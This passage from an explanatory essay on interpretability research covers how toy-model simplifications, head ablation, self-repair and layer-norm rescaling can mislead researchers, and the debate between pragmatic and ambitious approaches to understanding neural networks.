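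The simplified versions matched the originals well on familiar inputs and less well on new kinds. This could happen if, for example, a network represents depth on a continuous scale and a researcher sorts its values into ten groups, one for each depth in the training strings. The grouping loses almost nothing on those strings. But a bracket at depth 12 would land in the group for depth 10, so the simplified version would not distinguish the two depths even if the original represents them differently.

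Sometimes the simplified version handled the new inputs better than the original network did. This is also a failure, because a researcher who relied on the simplified version would overestimate the original. Either error is especially worrying in safety research, since the inputs that matter most are often ones nobody has tested.

### Removing the part from the full system

If a toy model suggests that a component is important, researchers can test this by removing the component from the full system. But language models can partly compensate for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed attention layers from a language model while it recalled facts, and found that later layers changed their output to compensate. This is called the Hydra effect, or self-repair.

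Suppose an attention head adds 2 points to a model's score for the right answer. When a researcher removes it, later parts of the network add 1.4 points more than before. The score falls by only 0.6, so the head seems to have contributed less than a third of its actual 2 points. If the later parts added the full 2 points, the researcher might conclude that the head did nothing.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda (2024) found self-repair in several model families and sizes when they removed individual heads and tested the models on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes it overcorrected, leaving the score higher than before the head was removed.

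Part of the repair comes from rescaling, without any later head taking over the missing head's job. Before a transformer produces its next word, it rescales its list of numbers to a standard size. If the list is (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by the length turns the 4 into 0.8. If a researcher removes whatever produced the 3, the list becomes (0, 4), its length falls to 4, and the same 4 becomes 1. Removing one part therefore strengthens what remains. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling could restore up to about 30% of a head's direct effect.

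Researchers can partly correct for self-repair by holding the later parts of the network at their original values while they remove a head. This measures the head's direct effect, and the difference between that and the effect of ordinary ablation shows how much the rest of the network compensated. Gurnee and colleagues did something similar with Claude when they stopped the J-space from responding to changes elsewhere. But a network with its later parts held fixed is another artificial system. Ordinary ablation measures how well the network performs without the head, so researchers have to decide whether their claim from the toy model is about that or about the head's direct effect.

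Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Setting a head's output to zero may give later layers a combination of numbers that never occurred in training, and the network may fail for that reason rather than because it needed the head. Many researchers therefore replace the output with its average, as Yin and Steinhardt did, or with the head's output on a different prompt.

### Checking progress on realistic tasks

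In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how neural networks work internally, argued in the post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers should check their progress on realistic tasks. The team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now preferred to start with a problem that matters for safety, choose a measurable task that stands in for it, and try simple methods before complicated ones.

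One reason was the team's own experience with sparse autoencoders. These tools grew out of the idea of superposition and break a network's activations into many features that people can try to interpret. Earlier in 2025, the team had used them to detect harmful requests. A detector that combined about 20 features did well on requests like those it had trained on, but clearly worse on new kinds. A much simpler detector, a weighted sum of the raw activations, worked almost perfectly on both. The features had looked meaningful to researchers, and the team needed to compare them with a simpler method on a practical task to find out that they weren't helping much.

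Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He defended the aim of fully understanding how networks work, and argued that the field was making real progress towards smaller and more faithful explanations. Knowing why a method works should help researchers judge whether it will keep working on future models, which may be very different from today's. On this view, choosing methods by their scores on present-day tasks could favour ones that are useful now but fail later.

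The tasks DeepMind's team recommends are also simplifications, and they can miss important parts of the larger problems they stand in for, as METR's automatic tests did. But a realistic task can at least show, often quickly, that a method fails. A researcher who judges an explanation only by how well it describes a toy model may take much longer to discover a failure.

Gao and his colleagues trained language models in which nearly all the connection weights are zero, which let them trace small circuits for tasks such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. These networks are much easier to understand because they were designed to be. Here too, researchers still have to find out whether the models people use do the same tasks in similar ways.
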